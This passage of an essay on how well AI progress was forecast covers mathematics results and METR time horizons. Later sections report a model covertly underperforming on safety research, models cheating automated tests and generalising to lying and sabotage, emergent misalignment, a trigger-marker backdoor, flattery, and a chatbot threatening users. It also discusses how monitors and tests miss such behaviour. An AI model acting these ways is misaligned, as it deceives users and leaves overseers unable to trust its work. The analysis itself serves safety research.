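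Some people did better than the curves. In July 2025, the traders in Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* correctly picked 2026 as the most likely year for AI to reach 80% on the benchmark, at 41%, followed by 2027 at 26%. A panel of experts was much more cautious at about the same time, and only 23% of them thought AI would solve the benchmark by 2030, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*.

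### Open problems

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) also asked its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians had solved one of these seven problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 and, according to Aigazine, a 20% chance by 2030. The experts disagreed a good deal. For 2040, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports 81% for the most confident quarter and 30% for the least confident.

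On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A straight line between the panel's forecasts for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about 2037, some eleven years after the proof. A single success doesn't refute the panel's 20% forecast for 2030, but this one came about four years before that deadline.

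In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a professional superforecaster on the panel says the question "didn't feel harder to forecast" than the others, but adds that how hard it was depends on how accurate people turn out to be.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a forecast was right. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem on its own and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In July 2025 the median answer of 16 forecasters was July 2036. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not settle this question, because Alpöge guided the work. On another Metaculus question, which isinlor (2020) posted, forecasters in November 2025 gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium Prize Problem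 to be solved would be solved by AI. For that question, someone has to decide whether a proof by a person and a model together counts.

The Riemann hypothesis was one of many open problems to be resolved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months before December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four. Nobody can score earlier forecasts against this number, because djbinder chose the list and the measure afterwards. Forecasters also had little data to extrapolate from. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a well-known list of questions posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. But mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without anyone updating the list.

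Experts close to the subject were making reasonable guesses about the models they had seen. The mathematician Daniel Litt, for example, observed in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models had not really solved problems that need creativity. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) dates his remarks to January 2026 and calls them obsolete by May.

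Part of the surprise at new AI abilities came from people not having tested existing models for them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten major open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Alpöge then gave the same problems to an existing Anthropic model, Claude Fable, without hints or internet access, and it solved five within a day. The earlier model already had much of the ability, just as GPT-3 could discuss any topic before players of AI Dungeon discovered that it could.

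This doesn't make the ten results easy to foresee. Alpöge knew which problems to try, and Mowshowitz notes that success is rarer when people give these models problems that no AI has yet solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems for its October release and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Someone who knew this rate in advance could have forecast roughly how many problems would be solved, but not which ones. Popper's argument allows forecasts of this kind, since one can expect a proof without knowing what it will contain.

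### Time horizons

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in its original data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

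*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast from before 2026, and it predicted progress that was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters' own review, published by the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Time horizons were a partial exception. They had kept pace with one version of the forecast (1.04 times the predicted speed) but fallen behind another (0.66 times), which first appeared in a graph that contained an error.

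The version that had done better implies that at the end of 2026, models will complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR's 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, so the figure for 80% must be lower. Unreleased models and easier tasks might narrow the gap, but they probably won't close it.

On 14 January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In February a new model reached roughly 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* records a similar change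 of mind after two consecutive rounds of models exceeded its author's expectations.

METR's November figure is much closer to Cotra's first forecast than to her second, though the comparison is inexact because the tasks had changed. Starting from five hours in November 2025 and doubling every 3.6 months gives about 50 hours a year later. By that estimate, her first forecast was half the correct figure and her second was twice it. February's jump was real, but one noisy measurement justified a smaller correction than she made.

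Forecasts that extended the older, slower trend soon fell behind. In April and May 2026, the expert panel predicted what the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of one model.

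Forecasts of how quickly AI time horizons would double had mixed success. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* gave a 70% chance to a doubling time under 4.5 months. They have been right so far, but they gave only 17% to the half-month range that contains METR's figure of 3.6 months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, since METR's figure still means a tenfold increase each year.

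Even a correct forecast of the time horizon leaves out work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful.

### Bad code and broad misconduct

None of these forecasts covered the behaviour that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant writes code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, they classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned. It said that AI should enslave humans, admired Nazis, and suggested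 dangerous pastimes to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither produced the effect. Flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain marker. It then gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and almost never without it.

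"Emergent" here means that nobody designed the behaviour, which is the word's older sense in machine learning. The researchers found the behaviour by accident while studying whether models can describe what they have learned.

Before publishing, they checked how surprising the finding was by giving other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones among them, and asking how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. This is better evidence than recollection because the respondents did not know which results were real, but they were not asked to make forecasts with probabilities. The list also described the behaviour for them, and when nobody has thought of a behaviour, coming up with it is the hard part. If experts found the result unlikely even after reading a description of it, they would presumably have been even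 less likely to think of it themselves.

Other groups soon explained part of it. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after this kind of fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. One feature had become much more active. In ordinary text it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model removed most of the misconduct. Another group found that a single direction in a smaller model's internal activity had a similar effect, and that removing it also reduced misalignment in copies fine-tuned on different bad data.

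On this account, the model had already learned to imitate unpleasant characters from its initial training text, and fine-tuning on harmful code made it behave like one in general. We can now partly deduce the misconduct from the parts of the network, in roughly the compact form that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. But researchers made this deduction only after the misconduct was discovered, and they needed a misaligned model to examine. Nobody can yet use it to calculate from a new set of training data how badly a model trained on it will behave.

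After the first case, researchers expected more and found that bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports had the same effect, even in a model with half a billion parameters. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment with models that learned to cheat on programming tasks by fooling the automatic tests. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) notes that this cheating generalised into lying and sabotage. By then, Anthropic's researchers knew enough to test for such a spread. As with the smell of ammonia, observing one case had made later ones much easier to predict, although they differed from the first and researchers still had to measure their severity.

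### Poor work without an admission

A more recent behaviour had been named before it appeared, but its cause was still unknown months later. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research than on comparable work of other kinds, and did not disclose this. Staff noticed it abandoning solutions that worked. An earlier model had shown essentially no such gap. The underperformance grew during reinforcement learning and coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the tasks, but OpenAI did not find out exactly why.

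Researchers had been testing models for deliberate underperformance, which they call sandbagging, since at least 2024, but nobody seems to have recorded a forecast of which model would first do it in real work, on which tasks, or how often. The case falls between a behaviour forecast for the wrong date and one that nobody had described, and such cases are probably common. A long enough list of possible misconduct will roughly describe most things that later happen, but developers cannot tell from it which entries to prepare for.

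### Searching without a description

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman argued that nobody can list in advance all the functions that organs may come to have, and the same probably holds for the ways a model may misbehave. Developers can still look for behaviour they have not listed, and there is some evidence about which methods work.

One approach is to examine a model broadly, without looking for a particular fault. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a blind test of this approach. They trained a model with a hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the systems that score models' answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the aim. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it. The fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not. However, the teams knew there was something to find, which developers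 usually do not know, and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate.

Questioning a model also tends to miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Betley and colleagues' model with the marker would pass almost any test that did not include the marker.

Comparing each model with its predecessor narrows the search to what has changed. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioural shift as a change between two successive versions that exceeds a chosen threshold on a chosen measure. In their hypothetical example, a medical assistant tells users to seek urgent help in 85% of the cases that call for it. The figure rises to 90% after further training, then falls to 20% after a change to the assistant's instructions. With a threshold of ten percentage points, only the fall to 20%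 counts as a shift.

This requires someone to have thought of measuring advice about emergencies, so on its own it cannot find a behaviour that nobody has described. Comparing the internal features of two models can reveal such a behaviour. The OpenAI researchers found a "toxic persona" feature without first guessing that it existed, by ranking features by how much fine-tuning had changed them and then examining what the top ones did. However, they already knew that the model misbehaved, and many internal features change in any round of training. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons with a placebo, a harmless change to the model, to separate the differences that matter from ordinary drift. They also point out that a difference inside the model may not affect the behaviour in question, which researchers can test only by altering that difference.

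Releasing a model in stages exposes it to far more situations than any test. A behaviour that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations would appear about 100 times in a million. In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited number of people access to a chatbot in its search engine Bing. Within days, users reported that in long conversations it threatened them or said it loved them. Microsoft had not foreseen how the chatbot would behave in conversations that long, and soon limited them to five turns. The limited release exposed some users to the behaviour, but Microsoft learned of it before most people had access.

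A trial with users can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI later explained that the update had done well on its standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it first had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The testers' unease was the better signal, although it was too vague to state as a forecast.

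Reports from users and staff can pick up things that developers did not think to measure, as they did with Bing and GPT-4o. Staff also noticed the covert underperformance, which most of OpenAI's automatic monitors missed. Such reports rarely show how common a behaviour is, because nobody counts the conversations in which it could have occurred but did not. Once staff had described the covert underperformance, OpenAI could measure it by giving Astra matched tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities work. Reports are also less likely to reveal misconduct that looks like ordinary failure. A user who receives a threat knows that something is wrong, but a researcher whose assistant gives up on a difficult problem may conclude that the problem was too hard.
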